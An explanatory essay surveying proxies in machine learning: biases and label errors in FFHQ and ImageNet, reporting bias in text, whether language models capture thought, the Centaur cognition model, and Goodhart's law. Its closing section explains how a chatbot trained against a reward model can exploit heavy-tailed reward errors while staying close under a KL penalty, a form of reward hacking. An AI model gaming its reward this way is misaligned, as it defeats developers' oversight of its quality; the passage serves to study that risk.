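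All the photographs in FFHQ come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges "inheriting all the biases of that website". According to *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* (2019), Flickr's users are mostly Western and post better photographs than people do on other sites.

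Software then aligned and cropped the faces, automatic filters discarded some pictures, and paid workers removed statues and paintings. In most of the remaining pictures, the head turns no more than 60 degrees from the camera. *PanoHead* (2023), which generates complete heads, therefore had to add 4,000 pictures of the backs of heads and 15,000 others taken from the side or from behind.

Walton urges researchers to look through FFHQ by hand, because the dataset explains many of the mistakes that generators make. For example, when a generator shows the same face from several angles, the expression may change with the angle because smiles and frontal views go together in the training data. A real person's expression does not depend on where the viewer stands.

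A generator can also copy the dataset's proportions accurately and still misrepresent the target. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had annotators label 1,000 people in FFHQ, of whom they perceived 69 per cent as white and 4 per cent as Black. A generator trained on FFHQ reproduced the ratio of Black to white faces to within sampling error. Developers often use a setting called truncation, which improves image quality by keeping faces closer to the average. At a strong level of truncation, the share of Black faces fell from 4 per cent to 0. When 80 per cent of the training faces were Black, truncation increased their share, so it favours whichever group is the majority.

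### One label for each picture

Unlike FFHQ, which has no category labels, ImageNet depends on them. ImageNet's developers searched image sites for each category and showed the results to paid workers, who selected the pictures that contained an object of that category. The label therefore usually comes from the search query, as Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, which are all ImageNet categories too, but a prediction of "desk" counts as wrong.

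Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as its test set. A third of the images show objects from several categories. About 12 per cent have a wrong label, including 3.8 per cent that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take an expert to spot. For example, a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a species that looks almost identical. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

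When the new labels are used and any correct one counts, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, stays at about 91 per cent, so its lead shrinks by more than a quarter. EVA-02 has probably learned which of several objects an ImageNet label tends to name, which helps only in predicting ImageNet labels.

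The new labels are also a proxy. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked for socks a few dozen pixels wide, so they asked instead for objects that stand out at first glance. Earlier relabelling projects had found several categories in only 11 to 22 per cent of the images, so the number of objects labelled in a picture depends on the instructions.

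Wrong labels also make it harder to build difficult tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that collecting the images many classifiers get wrong, an obvious way to build such a test, yields a higher share of label errors. A classifier may have given the right answer and been marked wrong only because of the label.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been testing classifiers on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade. Developers kept the versions that scored best, so they might have tuned their models to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by following the original procedure to build a new test set.

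1. They collected pictures from Flickr, using similar search queries and upload dates.
2. They showed workers grids of 48 pictures with instructions based on the original ones. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it for its category is its *selection frequency*.
3. For each category, they chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images. This gave 10,000 pictures.

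Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 83 to 72 per cent. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

A is accuracy, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the unlimited sets of pictures that the old and new collection methods would produce. A_S − A_D is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, A_D − A_D′ is the effect of the difference between the collection methods, and A_D′ − A_S′ is the effect of chance in which pictures ended up in the new test set.

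Chance accounts for about 1 point at most with 10,000 pictures. If tuning were the cause, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more opportunity to tune them. In fact the models with the highest original scores, which were mostly newer, lost slightly less:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scored 70 per cent on the old set would score 57.5 on the new one, and one that scored 80 would score 68.6. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues thought the more likely reason for the drop was that their way of collecting pictures had produced slightly harder ones, although tuning could still have inflated every old score by the same amount.

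They also made two other test sets from the same pool of pictures, changing only how they chose the pictures, and checked the labels by hand.

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per category | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take pictures that at least 70 per cent of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the pictures that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 |

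The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the oldest designs.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. They compare it to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads each time. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their future flips will be tails. Similarly, if nine out of ten workers select a picture from the raw Flickr pool, it probably scored that high by chance, because most pictures in the pool are less clear than the score suggests. An ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to be that clear, because ImageNet's developers had already removed the unclear ones.

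In a simplified model of this process with n workers per picture, a share n/(n + c) of the matched set has ImageNet's true selection frequencies and the rest has those of the raw pool, where c is a constant that depends on the pool. If c is 4, 29 per cent of the set is no better than the raw pool with ten workers per picture, and 9 per cent with forty. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, who on average selected the original images 85.2 per cent of the time and the rebuilt set's images 80.7 per cent of the time. After they corrected for the flaw, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

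Another explanation for the drop is that each picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 classifiers and accepted any correct label as an answer. The drop shrank from between 6 and 14 points to between 0 and 11. They argue that the rebuilt set has more pictures with several objects, 48 per cent against 16 per cent in the original. But the two counts come from different relabelling projects, and an earlier comparison of 1,000 pictures from each set found a smaller difference, 34.4 per cent against 30.0. If the annotators of the rebuilt set listed more objects per picture, classifiers had more ways to be right on that set, which would account for some of the improvement.

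In both explanations, most of the drop comes from how people chose and labelled the pictures. The classifiers kept their ranking on the new test set, but their accuracy fell. ImageNet is therefore more reliable for choosing between two classifiers than for predicting how often either will be right on new photographs.

### What more data can fix

Developers often respond to gaps in a dataset by collecting more. Walton sets out the reasoning behind this. Divide the target into categories, such as faces with each colour of hair. As a random sample grows, the probability that it misses any given category approaches zero. If the category makes up a share p of the target, then n independent draws all miss it with probability

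(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A category with a frequency of one in a million is missing from a million draws with probability 0.37. The probability falls to 0.05 with three million draws and to about 0.00005 with ten million, so more sampling fixes this kind of gap.

The argument assumes that the draws are independent and come from the target, but Walton notes that neither is true in practice. A thousand frames from one video add much less than a thousand separate photographs. The source matters even more. Let q be the category's share of the source that developers actually sample. If q is 0, as it is for the backs of heads in passport photographs, the probability of missing the category is 1 for every n.

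If the source contains the category in the wrong proportion, a larger sample reproduces the wrong proportion more precisely. The average squared error in the category's share is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of the target and 4 per cent of the source. The group's share of the sample is typically within 0.6 points of 4 per cent with 1,000 pictures and within 0.02 points with a million, so it is about 16 points too low in both cases. Very large datasets are also too big for anyone to inspect well enough to be sure that they don't contain the test examples.

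Changing the source or the sampling rule helps, as PanoHead did by adding the backs of heads. *FairFace* (2019) labelled 7,125 random faces from a large public photo collection to estimate the racial make-up of the pictures from each country, then adjusted how many pictures it took from each country so that white faces would not dominate. A dataset balanced this way doesn't match the world's population either. It suits a developer who wants a classifier to work equally well for every group, but not one who wants a typical sample of humanity.

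### Text in place of language

Language models rest on the same assumption about sampling. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, explains that the theory behind these models treats a language as a probability distribution over strings of words. Nobody knows this distribution, so developers train on a very large collection of texts and assume the texts are sampled from it.

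The theory leaves out everything that is not a string of words. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition*, a 2023 preprint, lists intonation, gesture, turn-taking, the repair of misunderstandings, and the common ground that speakers share. Stressing "Anna" in "Anna didn't take the keys" suggests that somebody else took them, while stressing "keys" suggests that Anna took something else, but the written sentence is the same in both cases. "The usual, please" makes sense only to a waiter who knows the customer. Audio would preserve the stress and video would preserve the gestures, but neither would record what the waiter remembers about the customer.

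Text also leaves out whole languages. No sign language has a widely used written form, and only 4,178 of the world's 7,168 living languages have a writing system. For the other 2,990, q is 0 in any collection of text. According to the preprint, BLOOM covered the most languages of any language model at the time, with 46.

Even a perfect sample of writing could be a poor proxy for some purposes. Resnik observes that "nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because most nurses today are women. Word frequencies do not distinguish these two reasons. A developer who wants a model to judge job applicants fairly needs it to use the first association and ignore the second. Further training can change a model's answers, but Resnik cites a study in which models that described African Americans favourably still showed prejudice against their dialect.

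### What people leave unwritten

People rarely write down what their readers already know, so text mentions unusual things too often and obvious things too little. This tendency is called *reporting bias*. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in 2013 by counting phrases in large collections of text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, that the phrase "people murder" is more likely than "people breathe". A program that used these frequencies to estimate how often people do each would rank murder as more common than breathing.

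Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested how reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious facts unstated, affects what language models learn about colour. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 ordinary objects appears in each of 11 colours. In the books, objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, came with a colour word in about 6 per cent of mentions, compared with 20 per cent for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

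They then gave language models sentences such as "Most bananas are", followed by each colour in turn, and recorded which colour each model gave the highest probability. The models were of the GPT-2 generation and trained only on text. For objects with one typical colour, the best model chose the right colour 43 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. The models' colour rankings agreed less with people's for these objects than for objects that can be any colour, although the difference was small compared with the variation between objects. The models' colour probabilities were also closer to the distorted frequencies in text than to people's answers, which is better evidence that reporting bias was a cause.

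### Images, scale and instructions

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Kamath and colleagues report that researchers overcame the problem of "people breathe" by adding large collections of common-sense statements. Paik and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text made fewer errors about colour. Kamath and colleagues explain that colour is easy to learn from pictures because a given colour looks roughly the same on different objects. A model that has seen black shoes and a black horse can therefore recognise a black object that nobody has captioned.

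Other omissions are harder to fix because captions leave out the same things that other text does. A person who photographs a dog and a cat doesn't write "there are no parrots", and seldom says which animal is on the left. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and checked samples by hand. Only about 0.1 per cent of the captions described where one thing was relative to another, whereas the word "black" appeared in 3.2 per cent. That is still around two million captions, so rarity is only part of the difficulty. Relations also vary more in appearance between pictures than colours do. For example, a photograph taken before a football match has little in common with one taken before an exam.

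On tests of position, counting, negation and the order of events, open models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. These were older models, such as OpenCLIP and LLaVA-1.5, so their scores do not show what current systems can do. But the sampling argument does predict that scaling up would not close the gap, because more captions from the same kind of writer leave out the same things.

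Asking annotators for the missing information worked better. Given the same photographs, annotators mentioned number and position two to three times as often when they followed the instructions for two newer datasets as when they followed those for COCO, an older one. Kamath and colleagues wrote further instructions that led annotators to mention what was absent from a picture and what happened before or after the moment it showed. Models improved when they were trained on these captions.

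## Written language as a stand-in for human thought

Annotators can describe what is missing from a photograph if somebody asks them to. Nobody can list everything that is missing from a written record of a mind, yet researchers use text as a proxy for human thought as well as for language. In doing so they rely on one or more of three claims:

1. Text records what people think.
2. A model that predicts text well must represent the thinking behind it.
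3. Such a model can take a person's place in psychological research.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a model might predict people's choices well enough to help a psychologist without representing how they made them.

### Do people think in language?

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that thought does not depend on language. If so, a written argument may not be a direct copy of the reasoning behind it. Their case centres on the language network, a group of areas in the left half of the brain that become active when people understand or produce speech, writing or signs. The network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to real words than to made-up ones, so it processes both grammar and meaning.

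Brain damage can cause aphasia, a loss of language. Some people with severe aphasia have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still do mathematics, solve logic problems, work out causes, find their way around and understand what somebody else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, too, the language network is largely inactive while they do mathematics, hold things in memory, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. These tasks use other brain areas. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may yet find a kind of thinking that needs the language network.

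In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) accept that language and reasoning use different brain areas but deny that this makes them independent. Vision has its own brain areas too, yet hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss. In experiments, people learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and they learn rules less well when a second task interferes with their use of language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if everyone around them can count.

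The two sides also disagree about aphasia. Lupyan et al. cite *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, which gave patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out the current rule from feedback. Seventy per cent of the patients managed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with severe language impairment did. Many patients who had mainly lost grammar did well, so the results suggest that reasoning does not require grammar but may require word meanings.

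Fedorenko and colleagues point out that damage to the language network often spreads to neighbouring areas that support reasoning, which could explain why the two abilities decline together. One clear case of severe aphasia with intact reasoning is therefore better evidence on whether adults *need* language to reason than an average over many patients. But such a case shows little about how the person learned to reason, because most adults with aphasia had decades of language first. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language are more informative about that. Lupyan et al. report that these children struggle to understand other people's beliefs and to reason about space. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that such children can still learn mathematics and build causal explanations, although some kinds of reasoning develop late.

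Some philosophers and linguists give language a larger role. Carruthers, in *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, argues that sentences are part of some thinking because they combine information from separate systems in the mind. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to talk to themselves. He also complains that Fedorenko and colleagues define neither "language" nor "thought", so part of the dispute may be about definitions. Someone who counts silent mental structures as language will not be persuaded by low activity in the brain's language areas.

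Text is an incomplete record of thought on all these views. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, writers have to translate their thoughts into words. If Watumull is right, thoughts already have a linguistic form, but people express only a tiny fraction of them. Reporting bias can also hide reasoning steps that seemed too obvious to write down. Some experiences are also hard to put into words, and Trott gives the examples of faces and physical pain in *Language models and the ineffable*. Doctors can learn something from whether a patient calls a pain "throbbing" or "burning", but the word conveys only a small part of the pain.

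### What a model needs in order to predict text

Lupyan et al. argue that a large network trained on enough text reconstructs much of the thinking behind it, even though the text may be an incomplete record. Text covers recipes, feelings and scientific findings, and a network predicts it better if it learns the patterns in the world that writers were describing. Vocabulary helps too, because each word passes on a distinction that earlier generations found useful.

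This argument explains why such a network could represent human thinking, but not why it must. Trott points out that researchers testing a text-only model have to put both the question and the answer into words. A model might be able to learn to solve any such test from words alone, and not necessarily in the way people do. At the extreme, a huge table of questions and answers would pass the test without reasoning. Lupyan et al. propose a more direct comparison between networks trained on language and networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at reasoning about people's beliefs.

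*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) defends the narrower claim that these models learn real grammatical structure and can therefore inform the study of language. It first argues that raw probability is a poor proxy for grammaticality. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

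A better test compares sentences that differ only in grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 does so in all but a few cases, while people who have to produce the verb in such sentences get it right 85 per cent of the time. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that models can pass grammar tests without having learned the grammar. A program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of one widely used test.

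Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) reject even this narrower claim in *Large language models are not about natural language*, a commentary on that article. They argue that human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, some of which people may never be able to express. Text contains only the flattened output of this system, so in their view a model of text is not a model of human language. They add that children need far less language than these models do, and pass through stages in which they use structures that no adult around them uses.

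Bolhuis and colleagues' main experimental argument concerns impossible languages, which have rules that no human language follows, such as rules based on counting words. They hold that children cannot learn such rules. A study co-written by Futrell and Mahowald found that models learned English better than impossible variants of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the clearest difference came from randomly shuffled words, which are not a language, and that two other studies found that models did equally well on text written backwards.

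The backwards result is weaker evidence than it appears. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens already seen, and this product is the same whether one starts from the first token or the last. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same average surprise in both directions, however much grammar it represented. The result does suggest that models and children find different things hard to learn. But it doesn't show that models store only strings, and the agreement test is evidence that they represent more.

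Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, separates two abilities that tend to be combined when written language stands in for thought. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, and functional competence is the ability to use language together with logic, causal reasoning and an understanding of people. He argues that language models are good models of formal competence but not of thinking as a whole. One of his examples is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 had a perfect score on a hard competition for high-school students but less than 75 per cent on one for third and fourth graders. Evidence of a gap in one model's abilities goes out of date quickly, but his argument about learning does not depend on it. He argues that human intelligence cannot have started from patterns in text, because infants and mice reason about objects and goals without any language.

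Tenenbaum therefore wants to use language models to translate rather than to reason. In a method developed by Lio Wong and colleagues, a language model translates sentences into a program that describes possible situations and their probabilities, and a separate procedure reasons with that program. If someone writes that Anna usually wins but was tired today, the language model turns both facts into code, and the procedure uses the code to calculate her chance of winning. This system relies on text as a proxy for how people use words but not for how they reason.

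### What a match with brain activity shows

Language models also predict activity in the brain. Researchers record the brain activity of people reading sentences and give the same sentences to a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's response from the numbers inside the model, then test it on sentences they did not use to fit it. Tenenbaum reports that even small models such as GPT-2 can predict responses in the language areas. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, cites a study in which models accounted for 100 per cent of the variance in some of the brain data, after allowing for noise in the recordings.

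Such a correlation shows that the network contains information that varies with the brain's response, but not that the two process sentences in the same way. If a brain area responds more to rare words, for example, any network that encodes word frequency will predict part of that area's activity. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the network with simpler explanations or change the sentences so that the explanations make different predictions.

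It also matters which part of the brain a model matches. The best-known results come from the language network, which is largely inactive when people reason. A model could predict that network's activity perfectly and still be a poor model of thought. GPT-2, which was bad at reasoning, seems to be an example.

### Language models as scientific models

Grindrod offers a way to accept language models' successes without overstating what they show. He treats a language model as a scientific model, which he defines as a structure that serves as a proxy for something in the world. In his account, it represents a public language, such as the English that a community shares, and not any speaker's mental ability. Many of the objections from Bolhuis and colleagues then lose their force. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, far more than any child hears, but a model of public English does not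 have to learn English as a child does. The choice of training text matters more, because a critic can still object that the model represents only its training data and not the language.

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt observe that scientists often use models that leave out causes. Newton's theory predicts the orbit of Mercury fairly well without explaining how gravity crosses space. Earth-centred models predicted where planets would appear, despite being wrong about the solar system. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that language models are good models of some aspects of language, because they capture which patterns would hold in sentences nobody has written yet.

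A linguist can use a language model to study which word orders are likely, or disable part of its network and see which grammatical abilities disappear. In people, linguists can study such losses only after an illness or injury. The model is a poor guide to why children make particular mistakes, because its training is nothing like childhood.

### Centaur

A psychologist who wants to replace human participants needs a model of behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) presents one called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists which one a participant chose each time and how many points they won. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model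 from Meta, to predict only the participants' choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

Binz and colleagues held back 10 per cent of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person actually made, converted from the average surprise they report. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular tasks.

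| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A new task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama at predicting answers to logic problems, a subject that Binz and colleagues had kept out of its training. Its internal numbers predicted the brain activity of 94 people doing a decision task better than Llama's did, but the improvement was tiny for people reading sentences.

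Centaur has already helped researchers improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighs both considerations can be read by a psychologist and fitted the human data as well as Centaur did.

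Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from learning and decision tasks, overrepresent people from rich Western countries, and exclude experiments that cannot be expressed in words. Centaur is therefore a proxy for people doing a certain kind of experiment. The held-out participants used to test it came from the same source.

### Predicting a choice and acting alone

In the main test, Centaur sees everything a participant has done so far and predicts the next choice. A simulated participant has to make all the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a simple rule. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. When the rule makes all the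 choices itself, it never switches, so it fails to reproduce the behavior the experiment was meant to study.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The recorded choices came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so this comparison is less direct than the others.

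In the horizon task, people explore an uncertain option more if they have six choices left than if they have one. Centaur's simulated choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had also simulated this task and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both results can be correct, because two players can have the same average score and exploration but respond differently to the number of choices left. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model did.

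These failures count against using Centaur as a simulated participant, even for someone who does not care how it works. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Chemists can use AlphaFold because its predictions are reliable, which is all they need.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it receives. They took the four tasks on which it did best and changed the text in three ways. One version had no instructions, another had only the list of past choices, and the third had a false instruction to always answer "J".

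Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false instruction. When given only the past choices, it outperformed them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and does not truly understand the tasks.

The version with only past choices is the best evidence for this, because it contains no information about the task. The false instruction is harder to interpret. The text that followed it showed a participant pressing other keys, so ignoring the instruction would help a model predict that participant's choices. A person given the instruction would presumably have obeyed it, so the test does count against Centaur as a simulated person. Centaur also did significantly worse with all three versions than with the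 original text, so it used some of what Liu and Ding removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Science* (2025) reported complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction would not explain anything even if these faults were fixed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method could fit any data with regular patterns.

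A planning task illustrates this objection. Players choose a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, then look for treasure where they land. Some players repeat whatever choice last brought treasure, while others work out which ship is most likely to reach the right planet. Centaur's simulated choices include both styles in roughly human proportions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts this match but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the choice of ship by planning. A psychologist could use Centaur to estimate how many people will plan, but not to learn how they do it.

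Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published its article. Later research has tested Centaur in the role its developers proposed. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of decision-making from fifty experiments, each with 25 copies of Centaur as simulated participants. The theories then had to predict the results of ten experiments with real people, and the paper reports that theories developed this way can generalise to humans. This is a more relevant test than predicting the next choice, because it checks the conclusions researchers would draw from the simulation. The test still needed human data, and a theory that predicts simple choices may not extend to other kinds of thinking.

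### Better models, worse readers

Reading times are another way to compare models with people, because readers slow down at surprising words. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that larger models with lower perplexity predicted text better but fitted reading times worse.

Oh, Yue and Schuler traced much of the problem to rare words in a 2024 follow-up. Large models are trained on so much text that they predict many rare words far better than any person can. Suppose a small model gives an unusual surname a probability of 1 in 1,024, a surprise of 10 bits, and a large model gives it 1 in 16, a surprise of 4 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds to reading time, the small model predicts a delay of 40 milliseconds and the large one only 16. For a reader who has never seen the name, the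 actual delay will be closer to the small model's prediction.

The general link between surprise and reading remains. Grindrod cites a 2024 study by Shain and colleagues that found models' word probabilities predicted people's surprise well. But beyond a certain point, a model can only lower its perplexity by drawing on more knowledge than human readers have. Psychologists who want to simulate a reader may therefore do better with a smaller model, or one trained on about as much text as a person has seen.

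## What happens when a proxy is optimised

The language models with the lowest perplexity fitted human reading times less well than weaker models did. This did not harm their developers, who were not trying to imitate readers, but a similar divergence does harm people who optimise a proxy because they care about the target it stands for.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here "target" means the proxy people aim at, not the goal it stands for.

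El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the proxy further stops helping the target, from a strong form, called *proxy failure*, where it makes the target worse.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and its target. They often occur together.

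In the **regressional** case, people who select items with high proxy scores also select items whose errors happen to be high. A school that admits the top scorers in an entrance test gets able pupils, but also some who made lucky guesses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone.

**Extremal** failure can occur when optimisation moves things into a range where nobody has checked the proxy. Suppose that h hours of homework a night produce h − 0.1h² units of learning. A school whose pupils have never done more than one hour uses h as a proxy for learning, and in that range the proxy is wrong by at most 0.1. At five hours the proxy is 5 but learning has peaked at 2.5, and by ten hours the proxy is 10 and learning is back to 0.

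A **causal** failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the target, as when a teacher alters marks. This can also happen unintentionally. For example, an engineer who uses past wind speeds to plan a large wind farm may find that the windmills slow the wind.

In the adversarial case, other people have goals of their own and react to the proxy. According to a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward.

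These mechanisms need different remedies. A longer and more accurate test would reduce the effect of lucky guesses, but it would not stop a teacher from altering marks.

### The selection effect

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, because every inexact proxy has some error to select for. Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the proxy equal the target plus an independent error, both bell-shaped with an average of 0. Then an item that scores m on the proxy has an expected target value of

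m × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 3 has an expected target value of 1.5. A score of 3 could come from a target of 3 and no error, or from a target of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the even split is about nine times as likely, because one very large value is rarer than two moderate ones. If the error's standard deviation were half as large, the expected target value would be 2.4.

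Random influences on test marks, such as a bad night's sleep, cancel out over many pupils, but not among pupils chosen for their high marks, because that group includes a disproportionate number who were lucky. Selection therefore turns random error into a systematic overestimate. Suppose the target values and errors of 1,000 items are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the item with the highest proxy score has a score of about 4.6 and a target value of about 2.3, while the highest target value in the set is about 3.2.

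In this simple case, stronger selection still helps. An item that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2, which is better than 1.5. The buyer of the top-scoring item should expect less value than its score suggests, but has still made the right choice.

### Heavy-tailed errors

That reassurance depends on how the error is distributed. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected target value of the selected items returns to the average of all items as the minimum proxy score for selection rises.

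The table shows this for a bell-shaped target with mean 0 and variance 1. One column uses a bell-shaped error with the same variance, and the other uses an error from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the centre but has heavy tails.

| Proxy score | Expected target, bell-shaped error | Expected target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
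| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 20 is so improbable that a score of 20 almost certainly partly reflects a large target value. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single very large error is a far more likely explanation, so the score gives almost no information about the target.

Chatbot developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's errors. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can answer almost exactly as before and very occasionally produce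 an answer with an enormous, undeserved reward. If one answer in 100,000 gets a reward of a million, it adds 10 to the average. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can grow without limit in this way while the divergence shrinks to zero and the answers get no better.

They then examined two open reward models by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

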